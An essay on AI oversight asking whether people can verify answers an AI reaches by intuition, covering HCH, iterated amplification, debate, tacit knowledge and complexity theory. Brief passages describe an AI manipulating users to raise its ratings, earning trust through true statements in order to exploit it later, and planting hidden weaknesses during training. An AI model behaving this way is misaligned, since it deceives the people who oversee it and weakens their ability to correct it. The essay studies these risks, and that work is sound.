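# Whether human overseers can verify what an AI produces by intuition without reproducing the intuition

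## Background: splitting oversight into small steps, and three ways to check an answer

Decomposed oversight is a way of supervising AI systems in which people break a hard judgment into small parts that a person, or a model that imitates one, can judge separately. Researchers proposed it for work that no single person can evaluate as a whole, such as economic policy or the security of a large computer network. A long-running dispute about it concerns expertise. Experts often reach their best conclusions by intuition and can't explain how, and it isn't obvious how a method built from small explicit steps can handle such conclusions. One common answer is that the overseer only has to check the conclusion, without reproducing the intuition. How good that answer is depends on what the overseer does in each proposal and on what "checking" means, since the word covers several different activities.

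### Why a person may be unable to judge the work

Training a machine learning system requires some signal of its performance. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sorted tasks by where that signal can come from. A program can score a game of Go. Driving is harder for a program to score, but a person can demonstrate or rate it. Other tasks are "beyond human scale", meaning that a single person can neither do them nor understand enough of the situation to judge an agent's actions. Their example is designing a public transit system. Developers could build the system and observe how it runs, but each new data point would arrive with a ten-year delay. They could instead train on a proxy that is easy to measure, such as user satisfaction in place of long-term benefit to society, but a system that optimises hard for the proxy may learn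 to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) starts from the answer instead of the task. A person can produce some answers, and can recognise others as good without being able to produce them, like a robot's backflip. Still other answers have flaws too subtle for the person to notice. A second AI system could point out such a flaw, but the person then has to decide whether it is real, and the criticism may have a flaw of its own, which would need its own criticism, and so on. In Go, this problem arises as soon as AlphaZero, a program that plays far above human level, proposes a move, because nobody much weaker than AlphaZero can tell from the move alone whether it is good.

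### HCH, iterated amplification and debate

Decomposed oversight rests on a general hypothesis about thinking called factored cognition, which holds that people can do hard thinking through many small, mostly independent steps. *Factored Cognition*, a primer from Ought, a research organisation that worked on the idea, connects it to the choice between rewarding a system for its final results and supervising the individual steps of its reasoning. Supervising the steps is possible only if the reasoning comes in steps that a person understands. The overseer then needs to be reliable only at small, local judgments and doesn't have to judge the whole reasoning at once.

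The purest version is HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described in 2016. A person, Hugh, receives a question and may consult a machine that answers exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine to consult. The result is a tree of copies of Hugh. Suppose the question is which of two transit designs is better. Hugh might ask which design is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each. The copy with the cost question asks about construction, maintenance and disruption, and further down a copy only has to find out what a comparable line cost to build. Each copy combines the answers it receives and passes the result back up. The human steps produce the answer, so everything that goes into it has to pass through a step Hugh can carry out, and no one in the tree inspects a finished answer that came from elsewhere. HCH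 is an ideal that specifies what a person would conclude with unlimited help from copies of that person, and engineers can only approximate it.

Iterated amplification is a training method that aims at such an approximation. A person $H$ takes a question, asks the current model $X$ a fixed number of subquestions, one at a time, and then answers the original question. Christiano and colleagues called the person and the model working together $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$. $X$ learns to predict the answers that the pair gives. At first $X$ answers at random and the person does all the useful work. Soon $X$ can copy the simple answers. The person can then handle slightly harder questions, and $X$ learns to answer those too. To save human time, a second model learns to imitate how the person chooses subquestions and combines answers. If all goes well, $X$ ends up behaving roughly like an exponentially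 large team of copies of $H$.

In this scheme, the person chooses subquestions and combines the answers. Combining them usually involves value judgments as well as facts, such as how much risk to accept for a faster line, and no outside measure of a good answer exists to correct those judgments. Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points. The model learned these almost as fast as it did from the correct answers, and it needed only tens of thousands of example decompositions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of examples. But a hand-written algorithm replaced the person throughout, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the results provide no evidence about whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

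The model doesn't have to reason in the steps the person used. Christiano and colleagues expected that it might learn to treat a problem as a whole, and counted this as an advantage because solving the pieces separately is often much less efficient. An amplified model can therefore have something like hunches, but it is still trained to produce the answer that a person reached by combining subanswers.

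In Christiano's wider research agenda, the overseer also audits the model. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable representation of his views, compares the overseer to a meticulous boss who grills an employee about a report. The overseer picks actions at random, demands justifications to any level of detail, and penalises the model severely if a justification looks subversive. Already trusted AI assistants do most of the inspecting. The FAQ also lists as a major open problem that nobody knew how to get a model to generate comprehensible descriptions of arbitrary thinking.

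In debate, the human instead judges between two AI systems. Both systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The human then picks the winner, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Irving and colleagues illustrated the game with a question about where to go on vacation. One agent says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first agent objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange stops when one side no longer believes that another statement could change the judge's mind.

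The judge in that exchange doesn't hear every consideration about beaches and February weather. A debate follows a single line through the tree of possible arguments, and the hope is that strong opponents will steer it to the point where the wrong answer fails. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) compares this to factored cognition: a debate eventually narrows to a claim that is easy to verify, much as a decomposition ends in subtasks that a person can manage. The human in a debate therefore rules on a disputed point within the answer, rather than building the answer as Hugh does. This approach depends on what Irving and colleagues called their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They supported it with an analogy to complexity theory and said that whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

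### Tacit knowledge and the connoisseur

The worry about expertise is older than any of these schemes. Its usual source is Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist turned philosopher who developed the idea of tacit knowledge in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person shows in what they do or recognise but can't fully put into words. The second book starts from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell".

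One of Polanyi's examples of a skill is riding a bicycle. *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (Polanyi, 1966) gives the physics of staying upright: for an imbalance of angle $a$ at speed $v$, the rider must steer towards the side of the imbalance along a curve whose radius is proportional to $v^2/a$. Nobody learns to ride by studying this rule, and people who ride well may have no idea of it, or a wrong one. Other examples concern recognising things. We can pick a familiar face out of a million and usually can't say how. Medical students struggle for weeks before they can make out true shapes in an X-ray of a lung. Polanyi called the explicit rules of such arts maxims. In a passage from *Personal Knowledge* quoted in *Resonant Thoughts* (2020), he held that maxims help only someone who can integrate them into a practical knowledge of the art.

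In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) also suggested why this knowledge is hard to put into words. He distinguished attending to a thing from relying on it while attending to something else. A reader, for example, relies on the letters while attending to the meaning. Someone who repeats the word "table" twenty times while listening to the sound loses the meaning, and a pianist who concentrates on the fingers can freeze. On this view, looking at the parts one at a time is a different act from using them to see the whole, and a person can't fully do both at once.

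Polanyi qualified this claim. He granted that motion studies can identify some of the movements that make up a skill and can help in training, and that taking an appearance apart deepens our understanding of it, provided we then put it back together. But a list of the parts leaves out the knack of coordinating them. He also drew on experiments in which psychologists showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects came to anticipate the shock but couldn't correctly identify the syllables that preceded it. Yet once someone had identified such cues, people could observe them readily, so an inability to tell is sometimes only temporary.

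The most important figure for oversight is the connoisseur, who recognises quality or authenticity without being able to state the rule that separates good from bad. Polanyi discussed connoisseurship in the chapter on skills in *Personal Knowledge*, and the 1962 essay gives similar examples from medicine and biology. A student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but the knowledge is useless until the student learns to apply it at the bedside. A taxonomist may need many years of practice before classing new insect specimens with authority. Polanyi thought that such abilities pass from master to apprentice by example. In a passage reproduced in Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority*, the apprentice picks up rules of the art that even the master doesn't explicitly know, by imitating the master to some extent uncritically.

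People can use tacit knowledge to check things as well as to produce them. A cyclist uses it to ride, while a connoisseur uses it to judge something that already exists, very often something another person made. Polanyi believed that scientists use it for both. He wrote in 1966 that no rules account for how a scientist finds a good idea, and that there are no firm rules for verifying or refuting a proposed solution either.

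### Generating, verifying, and three ways to verify

Generating an answer means coming up with a candidate, and verifying it means deciding whether to accept that candidate. The generation–verification asymmetry is the claim that verifying takes less work or skill than generating. Whether this is true depends a good deal on how the answer is verified, so the three ways of verifying need separate names.

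A **certificate** is material supplied with an answer that lets someone check it by short, explicit steps. Suppose a friend who knows the railways says that you can get to a distant town by six o'clock, and writes down the trains. You can check each departure and arrival in the timetable and see that each connection leaves enough time. You don't need your friend's feel for the network, and it doesn't matter whether the route came from long experience or a lucky guess. A mathematical proof works in the same way. However, a certificate supports only a particular claim. The list of trains shows that you can arrive by six, but not whether a better route exists.

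With an **outcome check**, you act on the answer and observe the result. Suppose a car won't start, and a mechanic listens for a moment and blames the battery. You put in a new battery and turn the key to see if the car starts. Again, you don't need to understand the mechanic's intuition. This check works well because the result comes within minutes, a wrong guess does little harm, and not much besides the battery could explain the change. The check is weaker without those conditions, as with the transit system and its ten-year wait.

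**Holistic judgment** is an assessment of a thing as a whole that the assessor can't derive from separate scores of its parts. Suppose someone shows their sister two drafts of a eulogy, and she says the second one is right. She may add that it is warmer or shorter, but she didn't reach her verdict by adding up marks for warmth and length, and a third draft could be warmer and shorter than both and still be wrong. She used her own tacit knowledge to verify the draft.

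Such a judgment is hard to convey to anyone who lacks the same eye. Landin (2026) describes the 1929 trial of Hahn v Duveen in *Connoisseurs*, a review in the art magazine Apollo. The art dealer Joseph Duveen had dismissed a painting as a copy, without seeing it, while its owner was trying to sell it as a Leonardo. Asked in cross-examination whether scholars use inventories and documents to decide who painted a picture, Duveen answered, "No. Certainly not." The jurors could have followed an argument from documents step by step, but they couldn't work out what the connoisseur's skill consisted of, and they refused to reach a verdict.

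A single piece of work can call for all three kinds of check. An official who receives a transit design can check the arithmetic in the cost estimate line by line, and can learn in ten years whether people ride the trains. But the official has to judge the design as a whole to decide whether it is right for the city. Splitting the question up turns some of that judgment into smaller checks, but in Christiano and colleagues' example, a person, or eventually a model that has learned from a person, still has to weigh the benefits against the risks.

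## The objection from intuition, the reply, and the answer to the reply

The usual example in the dispute about expertise is Srinivasa Ramanujan, an Indian mathematician who died in 1920 and left nearly 3,900 results, often without proofs. Alex Zhu's *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019) retells a well-known story about him. A friend, Mahalanobis, gave Ramanujan a puzzle about a street with houses numbered 1 to $n$, where the house numbers to the left of house $x$ add up to the same total as those to its right. The task is to find $x$ and $n$, given that the street has between 50 and 500 houses. Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction (fractions nested inside fractions) that solved the puzzle for streets of every length. When Mahalanobis asked how he had done it, Ramanujan said he knew at once that the answer was a continued fraction, asked himself which one, and then the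 answer came to him.

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah used Ramanujan as an objection to factored cognition in a podcast that Rafael Harth quotes in *Intuition*. Shah said that Ramanujan's account "does not sound very decomposable" and seems to call for "magic flashes of intuition". In HCH, if no series of steps that Hugh can carry out leads to the continued fraction, the tree never finds it. Zhu saw no reason to expect that explicit verbal steps could replicate the intuitions behind Ramanujan's results. As far as he knew, nobody since Ramanujan had reasoned in the same style.

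But Zhu conceded that explicit steps are good enough to *verify* Ramanujan's results, since later mathematicians have verified most of them. This concession is the first form of the reply to the objection, and the house puzzle shows how strong that reply can be.

### Checking the house puzzle

The numbers to the left of house $x$ add up to $x(x-1)/2$. Those to the right add up to $n(n+1)/2 - x(x+1)/2$. Setting the two equal and simplifying gives

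$$x^2 = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}.$$

Multiplying both sides by 8 and adding 1 turns the right-hand side into a perfect square, $(2n+1)^2$, so that

$$(2n+1)^2 - 8x^2 = 1.$$

This is a Pell equation, and the standard way to solve it uses the continued fraction of $\sqrt{8}$. Cutting that fraction off at successive points gives increasingly accurate approximations to $\sqrt{8}$, and every second one solves the equation: $3/1$, $17/6$, $99/35$, $577/204$ and so on. The top number is $2n+1$ and the bottom number is $x$, so these solutions belong to streets of 1, 8, 49 and 288 houses. The next street has 1,681. Only 288 lies in the range Mahalanobis gave, so the house is number 204.

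Someone who has never heard of a continued fraction can check this. The numbers from 1 to 203 add up to 20,706. The house numbers on the whole street add up to 41,616, and subtracting 20,706 and the house's own number, 204, leaves 20,706 again. Equivalently, $577^2$ is 332,929, which is one more than $8 \times 204^2$, or 332,928. A patient person could also try the other 450 possible streets to confirm that there is no second answer.

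The general solution also has a short check. If $p$ and $q$ satisfy $p^2 - 8q^2 = 1$, then $3p+8q$ and $p+3q$ satisfy it too, because

$$(3p+8q)^2 - 8(p+3q)^2 = p^2 - 8q^2.$$

One line of algebra therefore certifies infinitely many streets. Proving that the rule misses none takes longer, but that proof is explicit as well.

The story may exaggerate the mystery. An experienced number theorist could plausibly spot the Pell equation within a minute, and its link to continued fractions is famous. Bruce Berndt, who proved the thousands of theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks, was convinced that Ramanujan had worked out every step and that nothing simply "came to" him. But someone without years of practice wouldn't spot the equation so fast, and no one can learn from the notebooks which idea to try next.

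The house puzzle also makes the reply look a little stronger than it is, because the answer, unusually, contains nearly everything needed to check it. Many of Ramanujan's other results came without proofs, so other mathematicians had to find them, and finding a proof is a form of generation. According to the account Zhu quotes, researchers were still discovering in 2011 and 2012 that passing remarks in Ramanujan's writings contained deep, unsuspected results. An explicit check was always possible in principle, but producing one could take most of a century.

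Suppose Ramanujan had told a student that puzzles of this class deserve a year's work. The student couldn't check that advice by arithmetic. Trying it would use up the year in question, and the result wouldn't settle the matter. A poor result might be due to bad luck or a weak student, and even a good one wouldn't show what a year on another topic would have produced. The student could instead ask an expert, who would consider how the equation connects to other problems, whether the known methods are used up, and whether the work suits this student, and then give an opinion. G. H. Hardy, the Cambridge mathematician, judged Ramanujan's first letters in much this way. Hardy said that a single look at them showed that only a mathematician of the highest calibre could have written them. He was right, but he could see it because he was a leading mathematician himself.

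### Harth on mental primitives

Harth thinks Shah's objection points at a real problem but misdescribes intuition. Someone who catches a ball has no access to the calculation that put their hand in the right place. The answer to a small multiplication appears in the mind. A person feels at once that a conjecture is true and finds a short proof two minutes later. In all three cases the brain reached the result through hidden steps, yet we don't usually call it intuition once we can explain the result. Harth conjectures that people say "it's intuition" when they can't explain a result afterwards, however they reached it. On this view, nearly all the steps in all thinking are hidden, and Ramanujan differs from other people in how much work he could do in a single hidden stretch.

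Harth borrows the word "primitive" for a computation that the brain runs without conscious control, and that the person therefore can't divide. Most people have a primitive for predicting where a flying ball will land. A chess professional has primitives for judging how promising a position is. A method that works by splitting up thought can't split primitives, so it has to help people acquire new ones or rely on those they already have. People mostly acquire them through talent and long experience. Harth mentions the popular figure of 10,000 hours to master a field, which is probably not literally true, and notes that anything near it is out of reach for either HCH or debate. An organiser could start with an expert in Hugh's place, but the expert wouldn't acquire many more primitives during the process.

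This affects checking an answer as well as finding one. Harth points out that HCH and debate both contain a step that nobody can decompose. In HCH, a person has to solve a problem given the answers to the subquestions, and in debate, the judge has to evaluate the final statement. Every check therefore ultimately relies on somebody's primitives, which are sums nearly everyone can do in the house puzzle and a mathematician's trained sense in the student's year of work.

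A commenter under Harth's post described intuition as a sequence in which something magical happens, the person acts, and then there is proof of success. For example, the ball lands in the glove, or other mathematicians agree that the proof is sound. The reply to the objection is that we don't need to reproduce the magical step, provided that proof of success follows.

### The reply as an argument

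Written out, the reply has four premises:

1. A capable AI will sometimes reach a good answer by intuition, through steps that nobody can set out.
2. To supervise the AI, an overseer has to decide whether to accept the answer, and doesn't have to find it.
3. For the answers that matter, a check exists that does not need the intuition.
4. The overseer can afford to carry out that check.

It follows that the overseer can supervise the AI without reproducing its intuition.

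People who raise the objection accept the first premise, since they start from it. Much of the public argument about whether "verification is easier than generation" is about how much effort checking takes, which is the subject of the fourth premise. But the argument depends most on the third. If the only available check uses the same trained sense that produced the answer, it doesn't help that the check is quick. The person who said the second draft of a eulogy was the right one needed only a few seconds, but someone without an ear for such things could spend a week on it and still not know.

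The third premise is true when an answer comes with a certificate, or when its outcome can be checked soon enough and with little harm. The difficulty is the phrase "the answers that matter". An overseer could accept only answers that come with a proof or a quick test, but an organisation still has to choose what to work on next. If it refuses all advice on that question because nobody can certify it, its own staff will choose by the same kind of judgment.

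### Why the reply suits debate better than HCH

In a debate, the AI systems can reach their answers by any method. The human only rules on the point where the exchange stops, so the reply fits the human's job fairly well. HCH, however, has to find the answer itself, and verifying helps only if the tree can first produce candidates. For the house puzzle it could, because the copies of Hugh could divide up the possible streets and test them all. That would give 288 and 204, though not the general solution. Most questions don't have such a short list of possible answers.

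Shah described a harder case in the Future of Life Institute's *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah (Part 2)*. A group of people who don't know differential geometry are asked to solve the last problem in a textbook on the subject. Each person has only ten minutes, which isn't enough time to read the book. They would have a better chance of checking a solution written out in full, because each person could take a line or two, but they would still need to be sure that the lines were about the right problem.

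Shah noted that in debate, an opponent can expose a lie only if it has access to all the information the first system is using. Two copies of one model may share the same hunches, so the second copy may well detect that a proposal is bad. But it must then explain the flaw in a way the judge can assess. If only someone with the right training can see the flaw, the judge just hears one confident system contradict another.

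Zhu's worry about HCH went beyond whether it could find answers, because Christiano required more of it. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano defined a property called ascription universality. Roughly, a question-answering system $A$ has this property if, for any computation $C$ simpler than $A$, it has already taken into account whatever beliefs we could reasonably ascribe to $C$. Christiano thought that the alignment of iterated amplification largely depends on whether HCH has this property.

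The overseer needs to know this much because it is training $C$ and has to know whether $C$ is safe. A system could make true statements for years to earn trust that it plans to exploit later. Each statement would pass every check, but the overseer needs to know why the system makes them, and it can't learn that from the statements themselves. A person in the tree can ask whether a source has been right before, and a good track record can ordinarily support a conclusion. It doesn't help when the source has been accurate in order to gain trust it plans to exploit.

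If the system is a theorem prover that thinks like Ramanujan, then HCH has to know what the prover knows, beyond whether its theorems are true. Zhu took this to mean that HCH must be able to replicate the prover's intuitions, though he allowed that he might have misread it. A commenter under the post guessed that HCH would have to reverse-engineer the prover, work out why its methods succeed, and then reason the same way. Christiano had assumed that HCH could do this with a modest multiple of the prover's own budget. The commenter saw no reason for that, since understanding an opaque algorithm can require new theory, and the work required might grow faster than any polynomial. A weaker option is to treat as suspect anything that HCH can't understand within its budget. That would be safer, but it would also rule out most of what makes such a prover useful.

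A valid proof is enough to establish a theorem, whatever the prover's motives. But when we trust a recommendation about what to study, a good part of our confidence usually comes from believing that the adviser is trying to help.

### Leike: evaluating is easier, alignment research included

Jan Leike gave the most confident version of the reply in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He was then at OpenAI, which planned to have AI systems do much of the alignment research while people concentrated on evaluating it. Leike called it "a very general principle" that evaluation is easier than generation, and argued that this holds for alignment research too.

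His examples come from many fields. Most computer scientists believe there is a large class of problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match they could never play in. Shoppers can compare phones without being able to build one. Companies judge employees in far less time than the employees spend working, and reviewers assess in hours a paper that took its authors months.

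These examples rely on different kinds of check. A solution to a logic puzzle can be checked against the puzzle's rules, the score shows who won a football match, and a shopper can hold a phone and find out how long its battery lasts. Leike also gave nutritional supplements as a case where shoppers can't check quality this way. Testing supplements takes expensive laboratory equipment, so buyers can only take them and see how they feel, and low-quality products often flood the market. Of all his examples, academic review is the closest to judging a research direction, and Leike was most hesitant about it. He wrote that evaluating research is "notoriously difficult", and that his evidence suggests, but does not imply, that the principle holds for alignment.

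Leike listed other limits. It is easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a squiggle is your signature. An answer from someone who wants to deceive you may be much harder to evaluate than an honest one. For example, a malicious system could plant a hidden weakness in a model by controlling only the randomness used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss it. If reviewers can't run a piece of code for fear of what it will do, rewriting it from scratch might be less work than finding a flaw in it.

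Leike's best argument applies the objection to human research. If alignment work were no easier to evaluate than to do, a person who solved the problem couldn't convince anyone else, and every developer would have to solve it separately. Since we don't think human research is hopeless in this way, we already assume that people can recognise good work. One critic replied that people usually err in the other direction, by accepting informal arguments too readily, and that the history of philosophy is full of arguments that looked good but had hidden flaws. The critic seems right, at least on this point. Leike's argument shows that researchers must be able to convince one another, which they plainly can, but not that they are convinced of the right things.

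Leike's plan has a margin of safety, because he wanted people to mistrust the system and discard any work they couldn't rigorously evaluate. If they discard a proof or an experiment, they only miss an opportunity. It is less clear what discarding advice on direction would mean, because they will still pursue some direction.

### Wentworth: most of expertise is knowing what to look at

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks the principle is wrong for most things that people buy or delegate. He gives a formal argument from the halting problem (no general method can decide whether a program will ever stop), but he relies mostly on everyday cases. *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth* (Wentworth, 2020) tells the story of Louis XV of France, who died of smallpox in 1774. In the same year, by Wentworth's account, a dairy farmer successfully immunised his wife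 and children with cowpox. The king could have paid any price for that knowledge, but thousands of healers claimed to offer protection, and he had no way to tell which one was right.

The story supports Wentworth less than it seems to, because a smallpox cure can be checked fairly well by its outcome. The king could have paid for a trial of any one remedy, but he had no reason to try the farmer's before the thousands of others. So the case shows that it can be hard to choose which candidates to check even when each one could be checked, and choosing a research direction is a choice of this kind.

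*My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (Wentworth, 2024) applies the point to AI. Wentworth wrote that if he picked a random object in his house and researched it in depth, he would usually find that it was worse than it needed to be, in ways he hadn't known to look for. The maker had no reason to fix faults that buyers don't notice. He expects AI systems doing alignment work to leave faults that their overseers don't notice in the same way, and he expects HCH to make the problem worse because it delegates at every level of the tree.

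One of his examples bears directly on the third premise of the reply. Suppose you want the refrigerator that is best for you by your own long-term values, and an AI gives you a mathematical proof that a certain model is best. You can check that each line follows from the one before, but you can't tell whether the proof starts from correct assumptions about your values, because you don't understand those values well enough yourself. The same difficulty would affect a proof that some research programme is the best use of a laboratory's next year, because much of the judgment goes into the assumptions, which a certificate takes as given.

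Commenters on Wentworth's post made some fair points in reply. A buyer with limited time wants a fridge that is good enough, so it doesn't matter much that a month of research could find a better one. People also benefit enormously from relying on the work of others. One commenter said that learning more about a popular product had mostly revealed clever features they would never have thought of. Another distinguished outputs that leave a reviewer unsure from outputs that a reviewer wrongly feels sure about. A reviewer who is unsure can reject the output or ask for an explanation, so only misplaced confidence is dangerous, and this commenter thought it was rare in a good reviewer.

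I doubt the two sides can settle this by arguing about household goods, and in any case Wentworth gives "significantly-nonzero" odds to successfully handing most alignment work to AI. But his point about attention has some force for research directions, because nobody has a test for a good-enough research agenda that is as obvious as checking whether a fridge keeps food cold.

### The cost of learning to recognise a good cipher

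Cryptography supports the reply less clearly than it seems to at first. In the forum discussion of Leike's essay, one participant said there was basically no question that recognising a good cipher is easier than inventing one. A critic responded with the example of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used cipher. Before anyone could tell a strong cipher from a weak one, cryptographers had to discover the kinds of attack that a cipher must resist, such as differential cryptanalysis, which tracks how small changes to the input affect the output. The critic guessed that designing AES with that knowledge took perhaps a tenth of the effort of acquiring it. Even then, nobody knew how to prove AES secure. If people did learn how to recognise a secure cipher for certain, finding one would be trivial compared with the work already done.

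The "tenth" is a guess, but it rests on a useful distinction. One side is counting the effort of a single check by cryptographers who already know how to check, while the other is counting the effort it took to learn how. Both can be right about AES. The defender also has a good answer, which is that each step in that long education had the same asymmetry. It is easier to recognise an attack on a cipher than to come up with it, and easier to recognise a good formal definition of security than to write one. Someone who claims to have broken a cipher can demonstrate it by decrypting a message.

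This makes cryptography a hopeful example for fields where a critic can demonstrate a failure. Critics can do this less often with strategic advice. They can show that a plan rests on a false figure, but usually can't show in advance that it is the wrong plan.

### Carlsmith: some research is easier to evaluate than the rest

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) sorts research by how people evaluate it. In what he calls "number go up" work, people judge progress by a clear measure, such as how well a model predicts text. Evaluating normal science involves vaguer questions, like whether an experiment was worth doing and how to interpret its result. Humans still have a decent record there, which Carlsmith attributes to experiments and formal methods such as mathematics. Neither is available for evaluating conceptual research, such as philosophy, futurism and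 some political debate, so people think about it, argue, and come to a view.

By Carlsmith's definition, whether research is conceptual depends on the available checks, not on how much insight the work took. Einstein's relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it isn't conceptual research in this sense because people could test its predictions. In the comments on *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith made the same distinction between conceptual thinking that forms part of normal science and work that has no empirical check. He expects commercial pressure to make AI good at the former.

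Carlsmith puts "overall strategies and safety cases" in the conceptual group, along with agendas for research that nobody can test yet. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use. Humans have a weak record in such areas, where long disagreements persist despite evidence. Choosing the next experiment is less of a problem, because the result will soon show whether the choice was good. Deciding where to put fifty people for two years is closer to strategy, and the results come too late to guide the decision.

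He doubted that splitting the task would be enough by itself. A huge team of average crowdworkers seems poorly placed to evaluate new string theory research, he wrote, even if someone breaks the task into many parts and AI systems debate the relevant points in front of them. But he also wrote that to automate alignment research, people first need to evaluate work only at the level of top human experts, which is much easier than evaluating a superintelligence.

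Carlsmith's most constructive suggestion is to approach conceptual work indirectly. He expects AI to automate empirical alignment research sooner, because its experiments are fast. The automated researchers could then run large numbers of tests on oversight methods, for instance by checking whether a method recovers the answers to questions already solved. Those tests would show which ways of judging tend to work. But it is also a judgment to assume that a method that works on questions with known answers will work on questions without them. And even if every idea an AI offers is sound, checking them one by one won't reveal better ideas that it never mentioned.

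### When the check is itself an intuition

Someone who defends the reply can respond by dropping the demand for explicit checks. Art critics judge paintings they could never paint. An experienced research director can often tell which of two proposals is better. So a person can verify a piece of work by judging it as a whole, which is still much easier than producing it.

That is true, and it supports the generation–verification asymmetry, but not the third premise, that the check would not need the intuition. The critic lacks the painter's manual skill but still judges with a trained eye. Similarly, a research director who can pick out a good agenda has much of the sense needed to write one. Picking is quicker than writing, but that doesn't help an overseer who lacks that sense.

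The answer to the reply is that such oversight again rests on one large human judgment, which decomposition was supposed to avoid by asking the overseer only small, local questions. If the overseer looks at the finished strategy and decides that it seems right, the smaller questions may have informed that decision, but they don't guarantee that it is correct.

Whole judgments are also awkward to train against. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as steering a body of research, which includes deciding which directions are worth pursuing. It argues that if people reward an AI for work they approve of, its remaining mistakes will be concentrated among those that people don't notice. The argument applies even if the AI doesn't intend to deceive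 anyone. Geoffrey Irving, who led the original paper on debate, is a co-author.

Humans routinely rely on each other's whole judgments, and research still gets done. Carlsmith explains part of why this works with the example of a detective who hears an alibi. The detective believes the detailed, consistent story partly because the suspect probably couldn't invent one that good. The same story from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence. We also usually have some reason to think a human colleague is trying to do good work, which makes up for much that we don't check. Carlsmith thinks we might gain similar evidence about AI systems by studying their internals and their behavior across many tasks. We'd then be relying more on trust in the adviser and less on checks of the advice, which may be sensible but isn't the reply that Zhu's concession suggested.

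The other option is to keep splitting the question and accept that some of the parts will need judgment. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of asking how relevant a particular experiment is to whether the next AI system is secretly pursuing its own aims. Experts will disagree about that, and a wrong answer could invalidate the whole assessment. Splitting still helps if each part is easier to judge correctly than the original question. They say it is still unknown whether this is true of the hard questions in alignment research.

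Recombining the parts raises a further problem. Suppose ten papers each provide evidence that a system is safe. Their combined evidence is strong if they are independent, but it may be little better than a single paper's if they all rely on one doubtful assumption about how such systems work. Even if every paper is correct and an assessor judges each one fairly, the assessor can still be badly overconfident in the overall conclusion. An AI could pick out the few papers that matter most so that a person has less to combine, but then the person has to trust the AI's judgment about what matters.

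Bowkis and colleagues expect that in the later stages of automation, human researchers will work rather like a funding body evaluating the results of a grant. Funding bodies do support some good research this way. But unlike an AI trained on its overseers' judgments, grant applicants usually haven't been trained on the panel's past decisions.

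## What complexity theory proves about checking, and what it assumes

Leike's observation that some solutions are hard to find but easy to check comes from computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. The hope that a debate between two AI systems can guide a much weaker judge comes from the same field. Theorists have proved a good deal about checking, but every result assumes something about the question, the debaters or the judge, and these assumptions are hardest to meet when somebody has to judge a piece of work as a whole.

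### Solutions that exist and flaws that don't

The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that a program can answer in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. The class NP contains the questions whose "yes" answers have certificates that a program can check in polynomial time. If $q$ is the question and $H$ is the checking program, the answer is yes exactly when some certificate $x$ passes:

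$$\exists x.\; H(q,x)=1.$$

Suppose a school wants to fit its exams into ten time slots so that no pupil has two exams at once. Finding such a timetable may take an enormous search, but anyone who has one can check it pupil by pupil. Problems whose solutions can be checked quickly belong to the class NP, and those that can also be solved quickly belong to P. Most researchers believe that some problems in NP are not in P, though nobody has proved it. Irving and colleagues compared P to tasks that people can do themselves and NP to tasks where they can only recognise a good result.

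Now suppose someone tells the school that no ten-slot timetable exists. A single working timetable would refute this. To confirm it, the school would have to rule out every possible timetable, and nobody knows a short certificate that does this in general. Claims that a program never fails, or that a contract has no loophole, have the same form: for all $x$, $x$ is not a flaw. Complexity theorists call this class of claims co-NP. Some of these claims are easy to check. For example, a prime number is one with no factors except 1 and itself, and there are fast tests for primality. But mathematicians had to discover those tests, which depend on special properties of numbers.

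"This plan is good" contains claims of both types. Someone who says this about a plan to move a laboratory onto a new research programme is claiming that a certain series of steps can lead to a useful result, which is a claim that something exists. They are also claiming that no step conceals a disaster and that the same people couldn't do something much better. These last two claims cover everything that might go wrong and every alternative, so on the whole "this plan is good" resembles the claim that no flaw exists.

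Even this comparison makes the plan look better defined than it is, because NP and co-NP both presuppose the checking program $H$. We could write a program that would find the best move in Go given an enormous amount of time, but nobody can write one that decides whether a research programme is good, however long it runs.

### The dispute about programs that halt

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth objected to using P and NP to argue that checking is easier than finding. NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so he called the claim that checking is easier within NP "rather a less impressive claim". His counterexample is the halting problem, because anyone can write a program that halts, but no general method can check whether every program does.

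One commenter replied that for any fixed question, checking can't be harder than answering, because a checker can always ignore the certificate and work out the answer. This is correct, but it assumes that the checker can run the other party's method, which a human overseer can't do when that method is an AI's intuition.

Another commenter suggested a more familiar example than halting. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but someone who sees only the product would have to factor it to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. The obvious remedy is to ask for the two primes as well. The same remedy works for programs if their authors must supply a proof that each program halts, and the overseer returns any program whose proof is too hard to follow.

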